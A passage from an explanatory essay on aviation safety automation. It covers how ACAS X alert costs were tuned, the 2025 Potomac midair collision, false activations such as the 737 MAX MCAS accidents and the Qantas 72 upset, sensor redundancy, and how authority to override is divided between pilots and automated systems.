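These reductions may be overstated, because the recordings came only from encounters in which TCAS had issued an alert. If two systems each alerted in 100 encounters, but only 50 of those encounters were the same, replaying the first system's 100 would make the second appear to halve the alert rate. Holland and colleagues also tested ACAS X on models of particular procedures, which would reveal some of the alerts missing from the recordings. ACAS X also has a smaller alerting region, which suggests that much of the reduction is real.

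### Tuning the weights

The table followed its assigned costs exactly, but pilots would have strongly disliked the early results. Holland and colleagues describe nine rounds of tuning over fifteen months. In the first, ACAS X reversed its advice nearly five times as often as TCAS II. In one encounter it reversed ten times in 21 seconds and still failed to resolve the conflict. The team raised the cost of a reversal and made the cost of any second reversal infinite. By the last round, ACAS X reversed its advice about two-thirds less often than TCAS II.

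The early versions also issued fewer alerts overall than TCAS II, but more of the disruptive alerts that tell a pilot to climb or descend. The team increased the general alert cost and added a second cost that grew with the difference between the advised and current vertical speeds. A "level off" alert then had a lower cost than a "climb" alert when the pilot was about to level off anyway.

The team used "operational suitability" to mean how little a system disrupts normal traffic. They measured it separately from safety and acceptability to pilots, and required ACAS X to match or beat TCAS II on every measure. After each round, specialists looked for poor behaviour and traced it to a cost they could change. The final version still strengthened its advice 6 percent more often than TCAS II, because it tended to start with the mildest advisory and strengthen it if necessary.

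Parallel runways were harder to deal with because an aircraft landing next to another looks much like one about to hit it. In 2012, Kochenderfer and colleagues found that ACAS X issued 38 percent more advisories than TCAS in these approaches. Without more information about the pilots' intentions, the system could not distinguish a planned approach from a blunder, whatever single alert cost it used. The developers made a separate table for this procedure, and it applies only to an aircraft the crew selects.

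### Are the weights judgements of value?

Taken literally, an alert cost of 0.01 means that an NMAC is as bad as 100 alerts, which implies an implausibly high dollar cost for each alert. Suppose one NMAC in ten became a collision that killed 64 people on a regional jet. At the $14.2 million that American regulators use for a statistical life, an average NMAC would cost about $91 million and an alert about $910,000. Hardly anyone would pay that much to spare a crew an unnecessary change in altitude. The infinite cost of a second reversal is even harder to take literally, because it would make a second change of direction worse than any collision.

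Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos say they chose their costs "somewhat arbitrarily", and Holland's team adjusted theirs until the behaviour was acceptable. The individual weights are therefore better understood as adjustable settings. An alert cost can also stand in for harms the model omits, such as pilots losing trust in the system.

The team made value judgements when it decided what was acceptable. ACAS X could offer more safety for the same number of alerts, fewer alerts for the same safety, or some of each, and the team chose some of each. A lower alert cost would probably have prevented more NMACs but interrupted more normal flights. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos suggest either fixing a required level of safety and minimising alerts or, as in the Neyman-Pearson approach, fixing a tolerable alert rate and maximising safety.

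A regulator would therefore learn little from inspecting the weights alone. The designers' judgement would be much easier to challenge with a curve showing how many NMACs each alert rate would prevent and which rate they chose.

### The 2025 collision near Washington

According to Wagner (2026), in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, TCAS II gives no resolution advisories below 1,100 feet above the ground when an aircraft is climbing, or below 900 feet when it is descending. Its designers set these limits to reduce nuisance alerts, since aircraft near an airport routinely fly close together. Advice to descend could also send a low aircraft into the ground. In the cost model, the limits amount to giving every resolution advisory below these heights an infinite cost, however likely a collision is.

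On the evening of 29 January 2025, a PSA Airlines regional jet descending to land at Reagan National Airport collided with a U.S. Army Black Hawk helicopter, killing all 67 people aboard the two aircraft. According to the U.S. National Transportation Safety Board's final report, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), a conflict alert reached the air traffic controller 26 seconds before impact. About six seconds later, the controller asked the helicopter crew whether they had the jet in sight, and at about the same time TCAS II announced "Traffic, traffic" in the jet's cockpit.

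The jet was then at 448 feet, less than half the height at which it could have received a resolution advisory. A traffic advisory only tells pilots to look for another aircraft, and they are instructed not to manoeuvre on that alone. The jet's pilots did not mention the traffic aloud. The controller told the helicopter to pass behind the jet, but someone in the helicopter was pressing a transmit switch, which blocked part of the message. The helicopter's instructor said he had the aircraft in sight. Just over a second before impact, the jet's controls moved sharply nose-up.

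Wagner, who led the investigation's work on the jet's systems, concluded that TCAS II had worked as designed. The collision was the kind of missed detection that designers accept in advance, like a crash that Auto GCAS cannot prevent because the landing gear is down.

Investigators simulated the same circumstances with newer equipment. ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, gave its traffic advisory eight seconds earlier than TCAS II, but it has the same height limits, so it would not have issued a climb instruction either. In the simulations, lowering the limit to 300 feet cut the risk of an NMAC by more than 90 percent. Fitting the helicopter with ACAS Xr, a developmental version, cut the risk by more than 50 percent without any change to the jet.

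By a rough calculation, an instruction to climb could have worked. The jet was descending at about 460 feet a minute, and the helicopter was at about 280 feet. TCAS II is designed on the assumption that pilots begin a quarter-g pull five seconds after the instruction and then climb at 1,500 feet a minute. If the crew had heard "climb" 20 seconds before impact and responded this way, the jet would have passed about 440 feet above the helicopter. But a resolution advisory normally follows the traffic advisory, so it would probably have come later. With 10 seconds left, the gap would have been only about 115 feet, barely outside the definition of an NMAC.

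The 300-foot limit suits this accident especially well because the jet was at 313 feet about a second before impact. A limit of 400 feet would have blocked advisories for roughly the last 14 seconds. Before changing the rule for every airport, the FAA would need to know how often a lower limit would interrupt safe landings, which Wagner's results do not show. With an alert cost of 0.01, the extra advisories would be worthwhile if at least one in 100 prevented an NMAC. That threshold should probably be higher, because breaking off a landing a few hundred feet up is more disruptive than levelling off in cruise. A more selective rule could allow climb advisories below 900 feet while still forbidding descend advisories. ACAS X can already apply an extra cost to descend advisories at low altitude.

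Better collision avoidance would have been only the last defence against the collision. The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) attributes the accident to failures by the FAA and the Army in airspace design, oversight and risk management. The board had already urged the FAA to limit or prohibit helicopter flights near the airport in certain situations, according to *Preventing the Next Tragedy* (2026) by ALPA, the airline pilots' union. In January 2026 the board issued 50 more recommendations, 33 of them to the FAA. They include separating helicopter routes vertically from the paths of arriving and departing aircraft.

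The board can't compel the FAA to act. Its chair presented the findings to Congress in testimony dated 12 February 2026 (Homendy, 2026, *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*). Five days later, the NTSB (2026) wrote to the FAA's administrator about the recommendations. FLYING's *NTSB Issues Recommendations After Fatal D.C. Collision* puts ADS-B In at the top of the list. This equipment receives the satellite-based positions that most aircraft already broadcast, and can show a crew which way nearby traffic is heading. The jet did not have it, and as of the board's meeting in January 2026 the FAA did not require it.

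Approval of ACAS X has been slow as well. According to *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018), RTCA, which develops U.S. avionics standards, accepted it as the successor to TCAS on 20 September 2018. By January 2026 the FAA had approved the standards for the airliner version, but the helicopter version was still in development. Wagner's presentation proposed two recommendations to the FAA on the height limits, and one to the FAA and one to RTCA on the helicopter version.

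## Preventing bad data from causing a harmful intervention

ACAS X allows for ordinary sensor error by averaging the penalty for each possible action over the positions where the other aircraft might be. A broken sensor is harder to allow for because its readings can be steady but far from the truth. The computer then calculates correctly from false data, which can cause a forceful false activation. Engineers treat such an activation as a failure in its own right, and work out how much harm it could do and how rare it has to be.

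### How rare a false activation must be

For transport aircraft in the United States, the governing rule is section 25.1309 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the current advisory circular, describes one accepted way to comply. The manufacturer lists the ways a system could fail, rates the effect of each and shows that the failures with worse effects are rare enough. For a protective system, the list must include false activations as well as missed detections.

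| Class of failure | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, possible injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Crew too overloaded to rely on, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion |

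The limits are approximate. For a hazardous or catastrophic failure, a calculated probability of up to three times the limit can still pass. Minor failures need no calculation.

The one-in-a-billion limit comes from a target for the whole aircraft. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that regulators wanted all systems together to cause fewer than one accident per 10 million hours, and assumed that a large aircraft had about 100 failure conditions that could kill. Dividing the target by 100 gives a limit of one per billion hours for each condition. If an aircraft had 1,000 such conditions, all at the limit, the total would be one accident per million hours.

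The FAA also requires that no single failure, however unlikely, can cause a catastrophe. There are narrow exceptions, such as a failure so physically implausible that nobody expects it ever to happen. A manufacturer therefore can't meet this requirement by using one very reliable sensor. The requirement doesn't apply to failures rated as major, so the rating given to a false activation can determine whether a system may depend on one sensor.

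The scale limits the harm a system may cause, regardless of how much harm it prevents. Suppose an automatic recovery system prevented 98 percent of CFIT crashes at the F/A-18's lifetime rate, but caused one fatal crash per 10 million hours. It would save about 53 aircraft for each one it destroyed, but the rate of crashes it caused would still be 100 times the catastrophic limit. An air force, which sets its own limits, could reasonably accept that trade-off. Airline passengers have less reason to accept it, because airliners already hit the ground far less often than fighters, so the system would have fewer crashes to prevent.

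### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing fitted the 737 MAX with the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) because the aircraft's larger engines, mounted further forward, tended to push the nose up at high angles of attack. When a vane on the fuselage measured a high angle with the flaps up and the autopilot off, MCAS moved the adjustable tailplane to bring the nose down. MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two vanes on any flight.

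According to the NTSB's 2019 safety recommendations on the aircraft, Boeing had rated an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as major. That rating depended on the assumption that pilots would recognise the stabiliser movement and counter it within seconds. Boeing tested the assumption in a simulator by moving the stabiliser, but did not simulate the sensor failure that would cause the movement in service, or the other alerts that failure would set off.

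On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 took off from Jakarta with a left vane that read about 21 degrees too high. The false reading set off a stall warning that shook the captain's control column, along with alerts about airspeed and altitude. Once the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS began pushing the nose down. Pulling back on the column stops other automatic trim on the 737, but it did not stop MCAS. The electric trim switches on the control wheel stopped it, but it could start again five seconds after the pilot released them. If a pilot reversed only part of each movement, the rest accumulated, so the total could exceed the limit on a single activation.

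The captain countered MCAS more than 20 times over several minutes, then handed control to the first officer, who made shorter corrections. The aircraft hit the sea about 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people aboard, according to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Accredited representative to NTSC investigation of collision with terrain*.

Two cockpit switches would have cut off the electric trim for good. A different crew had used them the evening before, when the same aircraft did the same thing, and had completed their flight. The summary of *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019), by the Indonesian investigators KNKT, says the fault then went unrepaired because an entry in the aircraft's defect log was incomplete. It describes MCAS as "undisclosed", so the second crew had to diagnose a system nobody had told them about. According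 to Molloy's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019), the investigators listed nine contributing factors.

Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, about six minutes after take-off. It killed 157 people, bringing the total for the two accidents to 346. The left vane's reading jumped to about 75 degrees while the right one read about 15. By then Boeing had told pilots about the cutout switches, and the crew used them. But the aircraft was flying too fast for the pilots to turn the manual trim wheel against the force of the air. The flight data show that electric power to the trim later came back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. Ethiopian investigators blamed an electrical fault for the false reading, while the NTSB thought a bird had probably struck the vane. Either way, MCAS acted on the reading from one failed part without any check.

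In both accidents, the pilots were the remaining safeguard, and they had minutes rather than seconds. The extra time did not help much because MCAS kept undoing their corrections while the other alerts distracted them. Congress responded in 2020 with a law on aircraft certification. The FAA carried out one of the law's instructions in a 2024 circular, which tells manufacturers to document failure modes and how long pilots take to respond to them.

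### From one sensor to a whole fleet

The expected number of false activations across a fleet in a year is:

*N* × *U* × *s* × *q*

*N* is the number of aircraft, *U* the hours each flies in a year, *s* the rate of dangerous sensor faults per flight hour, and *q* the fraction of those faults that trigger the system.

AirlineGeeks' *A320’s Sudden Descent Linked to Faulty Computer* gives 76,785 flight hours for a 20-year-old A320, or about 3,800 a year. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 airliners flies 3.8 million hours a year. If a dangerous fault occurred once per million hours and the system acted on every one, the fleet would have 3.8 false activations a year.

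A rate of one per million hours is a tenth of the limit for a major failure. But if one crew in 100 fails to recover, the fleet has a fatal crash every 26 years on average, and the crash rate per flight hour is ten times the limit for a catastrophic failure. Meeting that limit would require that no more than one crew in 1,000 fail, which a few simulator sessions could not establish. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA estimated that the 737 MAX fleet would have about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime if nobody corrected the problem. The aircraft stayed in service until after the second crash.

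Requiring two sensors to agree greatly reduces the rate, provided the sensors fail independently. If crews detect a first fault at once and mechanics repair it after landing, both sensors have to fail on the same flight for bad data to cause an intervention. The A320 in the example averaged 2.8 hours a flight.

| Design | False activations per flight hour | In a fleet of 1,000 aircraft |
|---|---|---|
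| One sensor | 1 in 1 million | 3.8 a year |
| Two must agree, with independent faults repaired after each flight | 1 in 360 billion | One in 95,000 years |
| Two must agree, but faults stay hidden until a check every 1,000 hours | 1 in 1 billion | One in 260 years |
| Two must agree, but 1 percent of faults affect both | 1 in 100 million | One in 26 years |

If one fault in 100 has a cause that affects both sensors, such as ice or a maintenance error, false activations become about 3,600 times as frequent as they would be if all faults were independent. Adding more identical sensors would do little to prevent these activations. Hidden faults also matter, so the FAA requires manufacturers to eliminate significant ones as far as practical.

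With two sensors, however, a fault in either one can disable the system by making their readings disagree, so this fleet would lose the protection about 7.6 times a year. Two sensors are therefore suitable for a function the aircraft can safely do without, but a function that must keep working needs at least three, so that the majority can outvote a faulty one.

### When the majority is wrong

Voting among sensors failed on Lufthansa Flight 1829, an Airbus A321 climbing out of Bilbao on 5 November 2014. Two of the aircraft's three angle-of-attack sensors froze at nearly the same angle, so the flight computers rejected the third, which was working.

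The frozen angle-of-attack reading was harmless at first. But an aircraft stalls at a lower angle of attack as it approaches the speed of sound, so the Airbus protection activates at a lower angle as the aircraft accelerates. Near 31,000 feet, this limit dropped below the frozen reading. The protection then lowered the nose, and the aircraft descended at up to 4,000 feet a minute.

The crew stopped the descent after about 4,000 feet, but only by holding the sidestick back. They were high enough to have time to consult the airline's engineers on the ground. They then switched off part of the air data system, which disabled the protection, and flew on to Munich, where they landed safely. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) later issued an emergency directive, warning that in the worst case even full back stick might not stop such a descent. The directive required a procedure for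 shutting off the false data. The crew would have needed to know that procedure already if they had been closer to the ground.

Three sensors of different types, or in places where ice forms differently, are less likely to fail together. They are also harder to compare, because their readings differ slightly even when all three are working properly. If the designer allows too little disagreement, the system keeps switching itself off, but allowing too much lets moderate errors through.

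### Checking whether a reading makes sense

Designers can also test whether a reading is physically plausible. An airliner that has just taken off normally can't have an angle of attack of 75 degrees, so a simple limit would have exposed the Ethiopian reading. An error of 21 degrees is harder to catch with a limit alone, because the false value may be one that a stalling aircraft could reach. The computer would have to compare the reading with the airspeed, the pitch attitude and the other vane. A check that is too strict may reject a true reading in the emergency the system exists for.

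A check can also miss bad data. On 7 October 2008, Qantas Flight 72, an Airbus A330, was cruising at 37,000 feet off Western Australia when one of its three air data units began sending brief spikes of false data. The unit failed to mark the data as invalid. According to the Australian investigators' final report, the flight computers were designed to ignore a spike by holding the last good angle-of-attack value for 1.2 seconds. But if another spike was present just as the 1.2 seconds ended, the computers used the false value.

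False data led the computers to command the nose down as if the aircraft were about to stall. The captain pulled back immediately, but his sidestick had no effect for about two seconds. The aircraft lost 650 feet, then pitched down again less than three minutes later. The two dives injured at least 119 of the 315 people aboard, 12 of them seriously. The crew could not have prevented the first dive because they had no usable warning. They recovered from both dives and diverted to Learmonth.

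The investigators knew of only one such dive in 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the related A340. That is about 3.6 per 100 million hours, within the limit for a hazardous failure. But with only one event, the estimate is imprecise, and its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about one in a billion hours, the catastrophic limit, to one in 5 million, twice the hazardous limit.

### Limiting what a false activation can do

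No check catches every bad reading, so designers also limit the harm one can cause. In its statement on the Lion Air report, Boeing said that the redesigned MCAS would turn on only if both sensors agreed, would activate only once in response to a false reading, and would never move the stabiliser further than a pilot could counter with the control column. If the sensors disagree by too much, the system stays off for the rest of the flight.

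Boeing claimed that the changes would prevent the conditions of the Lion Air accident "from ever happening again". That is reasonable for a single faulty vane, but too strong for two vanes frozen at the same angle, as on the Lufthansa flight, because their readings would agree. The other two limits would still protect the aircraft in that case. The main reason to limit a system's power even after adding sensors is that one activation the pilots can counteract is much less dangerous than a series they can't.

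Limiting a system's power is a greater drawback when the real emergency calls for a violent manoeuvre. If the designers of Auto GCAS capped the fly-up at 2 g, a false activation would be gentler, but pulling out of the 45-degree dive in the earlier example would take about 1,050 metres of height instead of 290. The fly-up would have to begin more than five seconds earlier, far more than the 1.5 seconds that pilots accept. Boeing could reduce MCAS's power because the system was meant to change how the aircraft handled, not to save it from an imminent crash.

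Limits on repeated activation need similar care, because a fly-up that worked only once per flight would not save a pilot who remained unconscious and fell into a second dive. A better limit allows another activation only after the first danger has clearly ended. The reading from a vane stuck at a high angle would never show that the danger had ended, so it could trigger the system at most once.

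### Switching off when in doubt

Auto GCAS depends on equipment that has no backup on the F-16. Backing up all of it would be expensive, so the designers duplicated only the most dangerous part, which Griffin and colleagues call the flight control coupler. The coupler commands the fly-up and can cancel the pilot's inputs, so they required it to run on redundant hardware certified as critical to flight. In their design for older F-16s, each of the flight control computer's four redundant branches gets its own digital processor, and data links between the processors help manage failures.

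Terrain scanning, navigation and trajectory prediction can run on equipment without backups. Software in the flight control system called the System Wide Integrity Monitors checks the health of these parts and determines whether a fly-up would be safe. A fault in the navigation system should therefore block a fly-up instead of causing one. The FAA VAIL Project, which develops open-source ground collision avoidance software, applies the same rule when the software can't verify the attitude sensors' readings.

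Switching the system off when its data is doubtful also removes its protection. In the F-16 business case, the system saves 14.2 aircraft over 14 years. If the monitors switched it off for 7 percent of flying hours, and danger was equally likely in those hours, the fleet would lose about one more aircraft over that period. Switching off is therefore worthwhile if acting on doubtful data during those hours would have destroyed more than one aircraft. If most of the monitors' alarms come from healthy equipment, the fleet loses protection and gains little safety.

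Health checks also can't detect every kind of bad data. If the terrain map shows a hill that does not exist, the system will pull up to avoid it even when the computer reading the map is working perfectly. The system therefore needs checks on the accuracy of the data itself as well as health checks.

Inaction is the safe choice for Auto GCAS because an F-16 flies normally without it. A fault is harder to handle in a computer that moves the control surfaces all the time, because that computer can't stop unless another takes over, and the handover can go wrong.

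### The JetBlue upset of October 2025

A handover may have been involved when a JetBlue Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark suddenly pitched down at 35,000 feet on 30 October 2025. The aircraft lost about 100 feet in smooth air and clear weather, according to NTSB Reports (2025), an independent site that republishes the board's records. Four flight attendants and 18 passengers had minor injuries, and the crew diverted to Tampa.

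The A320 has two elevator aileron computers (ELACs), which move the surfaces that control pitch and roll. Preliminary data in *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, from the French investigation bureau (BEA), indicate that the dive lasted four or five seconds before the autopilot corrected it, and that it probably occurred as control switched between the two computers. In its defect report to the FAA, reproduced in AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset*, JetBlue identified the second ELAC as the source and said the autopilot had stayed on throughout.

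Automation ended this dive, and the public evidence points to a control fault as the cause, rather than an automated intervention like those on the Qantas and Lufthansa flights. The ELACs run some of the A320's flight envelope protections, as AirlineGeeks explains, but no investigator has reported that one activated.

The cause is less certain. Airbus (2025) announced on 28 November that intense solar radiation might corrupt data critical to the flight controls. SCSC (2026), the newsletter of the Safety-Critical Systems Club, describes the suspected mechanism as a single event upset, in which one high-energy particle changes a 0 to a 1, or the reverse, in a computer's memory or processor. Cosmic rays can also do this, even without a solar storm. *Single Event Upset*, from the Belgian solar research centre SIDC, describes a particle as the most likely trigger. But in July 2026, EASA's *Airworthiness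 Directive 2026-0134* (2026) still called the ELAC malfunction only a "possible contributing factor", and the NTSB's investigation was still open in May.

Extra angle-of-attack sensors would not help against this kind of fault, because the corruption happens inside the computer after the sensors take their readings. A contributor to the mailing-list discussion *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?* lists the standard defences. A parity bit reveals that a stored number has changed. A Hamming code uses extra bits to correct a single error, and keeping three copies lets the computer take the majority value. These methods use memory and processing time. The contributor guesses, without confirmation from Airbus, that the newer software, L104, added a function without protecting its data, since the remedy was to go back to the previous version, L103+.

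Regulators acted before anyone had proved the cause. EASA warned that in the worst case an uncommanded elevator movement could overstress the aircraft's structure, which would be a catastrophic failure. Its emergency directive required airlines to replace or modify every affected computer before the aircraft's next flight after 29 November. The only exception was up to three flights without passengers to reach a place where mechanics could do the work. Aviation Week's *EASA Orders Immediate Airbus A320 Flight Control Software Changes* (2025) reports that operators of about 6,000 aircraft rushed to make the changes over a weekend.

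One event, with no serious injuries, can't show that a fault occurs more than once in a billion hours. The case for acting rested on the severity of the worst outcome and the low cost of the repair. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) covered 2,007 American aircraft. About 550 of them might need the repair, which would take three hours of labour per aircraft. The directive put the total labour cost at $140,250, about 1 percent of the value American regulators place on preventing one death. This estimate excludes parts and cancelled flights, which probably cost the airlines far more.

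## Deciding who can override whom

Checks on sensors and computers miss some faults, so a person may have to stop an automated intervention that has gone wrong, as the 737 MAX crews tried to do. But a confused pilot could use the same control to stop an intervention that is saving his life. Designers can divide the authority to override in six main ways.

| Arrangement | What the person can do | Where it suits |
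|---|---|---|
| Prior consent | Nothing happens until the person agrees | There is plenty of time, and a false activation could do great harm |
| Veto within a time limit | Object before a deadline, or the action goes ahead | The person may be unconscious, but the danger is minutes away |
| Interruption by control input | Stop an action that has already begun | The machine can't wait, but an alert person may see that it is wrong |
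| Off switch | Disable the system | The aircraft flies safely without it |
| Selectable protection | Change how early the system acts | Normal safety margins differ from task to task |
| Limit the operator cannot exceed | Fly freely inside the limit, but not beyond it | Going further is almost never right, and the data is reliable |

If the operator doesn't respond, a machine that needs consent does not act, while one subject to a veto goes ahead. Operators can also consent in advance. A pilot who takes off with Auto GCAS switched on has agreed to any fly-up during the flight, much as a ship's crew agrees to a defensive gun firing by putting it in automatic mode.

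### When a veto is real

A veto is worth something only if the person has time to use it:

time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to act < time available

If a person needs more time to answer than the machine has to act, the designer has two bad options: let the machine wait for an answer and act too late, or let it act before anyone could have answered.

The F-16 dive over Arizona fails this test. The aircraft would have lost about 4,500 feet during a five-second wait for an objection, and the actual recovery ended less than 3,000 feet above the desert, so the wait would have killed the trainee, who was unconscious and could not have objected. Even an alert pilot could have made little use of a veto, because Auto GCAS acts no more than about 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment, which leaves hardly any time to judge whether the recovery is needed.

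In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) similarly argued that industrial plants need a reliable automatic response to any failure that develops within a few seconds. If engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable, she concluded, nobody should build the plant.

The two conscious pilots aboard a Beechcraft King Air had time to override Garmin's emergency autoland system when it took over the aircraft in Colorado on 20 December 2025. AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025) describes a radio recording in which the system's synthetic voice announced a landing "in 19 minutes". If the pilots had needed one minute to notice that the system was flying, five minutes to assess the aircraft, two minutes to decide and five seconds to disconnect, they would have used about eight of those 19 minutes.

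The pilots would have had much less time to correct a fault during the landing itself. An aircraft approaching at 110 knots on a normal 3-degree slope descends at about 580 feet a minute, so at 50 feet it is roughly five seconds from the runway. So even a crew that had ample time to decline an automatic landing can have almost no time to correct a fault once the aircraft is near the ground.

### What an override costs and what it saves

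An override lets pilots cancel false activations, but it does harm when they cancel correct ones. The main worry is that disoriented pilots will do this. If a pilot in cloud feels level while his aircraft is banked, a correct recovery will feel like a roll in the wrong direction, and he may fight it.

Suppose a system activates 100 times, 90 of them for a real threat, and pilots can override it. If they wrongly cancel 5 percent of the real activations, 4.5 aircraft crash that the system would have saved. If they also cancel 80 percent of the false ones, they stop eight false activations. Whether the override saves more aircraft than it loses depends on how many of those eight would have been fatal. If one false activation in 1,000 would have been, the override saves less than a hundredth of an aircraft, and if nearly all would have been, it saves almost eight. With these invented rates, the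 override breaks even when 56 percent of uninterrupted false activations would destroy the aircraft.

A second reason to limit a system's power is that the crew has less need to stop a false activation if it is brief and mild. The designer then has less reason to give a disoriented pilot that option. But this calculation omits the risk that pilots will reject a system they can't stop, and so lose its protection.

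### Hard limits and soft limits

Airbus and Boeing differ on whether pilots can override the flight computers. Airbus's fly-by-wire airliners have hard limits: the computers normally prevent the pilot from banking past 67 degrees or, with the flaps up, pulling more than 2.5 g, however far he moves the sidestick. On Boeing's 777 and 787 the limits are soft. Past about 35 degrees of bank, the control wheel becomes harder to turn, but a pilot who applies enough force can still roll further.

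The best argument for hard limits is that they let a frightened pilot use the aircraft's full performance. If a hillside appears ahead, he can pull the stick all the way back without worrying about stalling or breaking the wings. A pilot without that protection has to judge how hard to pull, and may pull too gently. The pull-up formula used earlier for the F-16 shows that an aircraft in a 30-degree dive at 200 metres a second loses about 350 metres of height at 2.5 g and about 510 at a cautious 2 g.

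The same dive also provides the best argument for soft limits. Certification rules require an airliner's structure to withstand 1.5 times the greatest load expected in service, so an aircraft designed for 2.5 g should hold together up to 3.75 g, though it may bend. A pull-up at 3.5 g would need only about 210 metres of height. A pilot 250 metres above the ground would therefore survive with a damaged aircraft, but would crash if a hard limit held him to 2.5 g. In a similar case in 1985, China Airlines Flight 006, a Boeing 747 without hard limits, fell about 30,000 feet over the Pacific, and the crew pulled about 5 g in recovering. The aircraft lost parts of its tail, but everyone aboard survived.

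Hesitation is probably a more common problem than needing to overstress the aircraft, which favours hard limits as long as the data is good. When the data is bad, hard limits can prevent the pilot from fully controlling the aircraft. The Qantas A330 captain's sidestick did nothing for about two seconds, and the Lufthansa crew had to switch off part of the air data system to regain full control. Crews can therefore get around even Airbus's hard limits, but only if they know how and have time. It is hard to tell from accident rates which approach is safer, because the two manufacturers' aircraft differ in many other ways.

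### How Auto GCAS combines them

Auto GCAS places no hard limit on the pilot's authority. Hobbs and colleagues list four requirements that give the pilot control over the system. The designers put the ability to interrupt a fly-up and the ability to start one manually under "do no harm", and the off switch and the choice of protection level under "do not interfere".

Manual engagement is the reverse of an override. A pilot who realises that he no longer knows which way is up can hand the aircraft over before the system would have acted by itself. An automatic trigger alone doesn't give this protection, since a pilot may be disoriented for several seconds before the computer predicts a crash.

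Interruption works better if the pilot can quickly recognise what the machine is doing. The system has to signal when a fly-up starts and ends, and it always uses the roll to wings level and pull-up that pilots learn in training. Hobbs and colleagues report that this familiarity made pilots view the system very favourably. It also helps them understand what is happening sooner. The trainee over Arizona woke in the middle of a fly-up and pulled in the same direction.

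The off switch also helped win pilots' trust, but it is riskier than the control that interrupts a single fly-up, because it removes the protection until someone remembers to switch the system back on. Auto GCAS also protects a disoriented pilot less securely than an unconscious one, because a disoriented pilot can still cancel a fly-up that he needs.

### Two authorities over Überlingen

An override can also fail because nobody has settled which of two instructions takes priority. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were converging at 36,000 feet near Überlingen, in southern Germany. Both aircraft had TCAS II, and one controller in Zurich was responsible for them. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from the German accident investigation bureau BFU, reconstructs the last minute before the collision.

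| Seconds before collision | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS: "traffic, traffic" | TCAS: "traffic, traffic" |
| 43 | Controller starts telling the crew to descend | |
| 36 | TCAS: "climb, climb"; the pilot pushes the nose down | TCAS: "descend, descend" |
| 34 | | Pilot switches off the autopilot and descends |
| 29 | Controller repeats the order to descend | |
| 22 | | TCAS: "increase descent" |
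| 13 | | Crew reports a TCAS descent; the controller does not take it in |
| 8 | TCAS: "increase climb"; the aircraft is still descending | |
| 0 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

All 71 people on the two aircraft died. The Tupolev's copilot had pointed out that the TCAS command was to climb, but the instructor in command replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller then told them the other aircraft was to their right, when it was to their left.

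The controller did not know that TCAS had issued any advice. He was working two radar screens alone while his colleague rested. Maintenance work had disabled his visual conflict alert and, for most of the preceding ten minutes, his direct telephone lines to neighbouring centres. The aircraft collided because one crew followed the controller's instruction and the other followed TCAS. According to the BFU's analysis, the controller's instruction, though late, would have prevented the collision if TCAS had not reacted. The coordinated advice from TCAS would also have separated the aircraft if both crews had followed it.

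TCAS could reverse its advice if an encounter changed, but only under conditions meant to prevent frequent reversals. One condition required the aircraft to be more than 100 feet apart already in the new direction. The Tupolev and the Boeing were descending almost together, so neither system reversed its advice.

The written rules gave the Tupolev's crew poor guidance. Under international procedures, nothing was to stop pilots from using their best judgement to resolve a conflict. The TCAS manufacturer's guide called the system a backup to air traffic control, and the Tupolev's operations manual treated the controller's instructions as one of the most important protections against collision. The BFU argued that leaving the choice to the pilot was a mistake in this situation, because he has no better basis for a decision than TCAS. The controller had even worse information, since his screen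 could not have shown him that the Boeing was descending until an update 20 seconds before the collision.

Three months after the accident, the BFU recommended requiring pilots to follow a resolution advisory whatever the controller says, unless doing so is too dangerous. The procedures of the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency for air transport, now include this rule and also forbid manoeuvring in the opposite direction to an advisory. Once a pilot reports an advisory, the controller must stop trying to change the aircraft's path until the crew reports that the conflict is over.

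Crews do not always follow a clear rule. In June 2011 two aircraft passed 50 feet apart vertically and 0.6 nautical miles horizontally near Bern. One crew first followed its advisory and then obeyed the controller, according to a summary of the Swiss investigation posted on a pilots' forum by Squawk7777 (2013).

### Letting the autopilot fly the advisory

One remedy is to have the autopilot carry out the TCAS advisory. Airbus first certified such a mode on the A380 in 2009. When TCAS advises a climb or descent, the autopilot flies the required vertical speed, and when the conflict ends it brings the aircraft back towards its assigned altitude. The pilots can disconnect it at any point, but if they hesitate, the aircraft still follows the advisory.

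Überlingen and Bern show that pilots sometimes disobey, but two cases are too few to show how often. A rough calculation shows why the rate matters. About 1.6 percent of the original risk remains if both crews follow TCAS, and about 12.5 percent if only one aircraft has it, according to the figures from Katz and colleagues in the section on collision avoidance. The calculation assumes that a crew that ignores an advisory is no better off than one without TCAS, and that the two crews decide independently.

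| Chance that each crew complies | Share of the original risk that remains |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1.6% |
| 99% | 1.8% |
| 90% | 4.5% |
| 80% | 9.0% |

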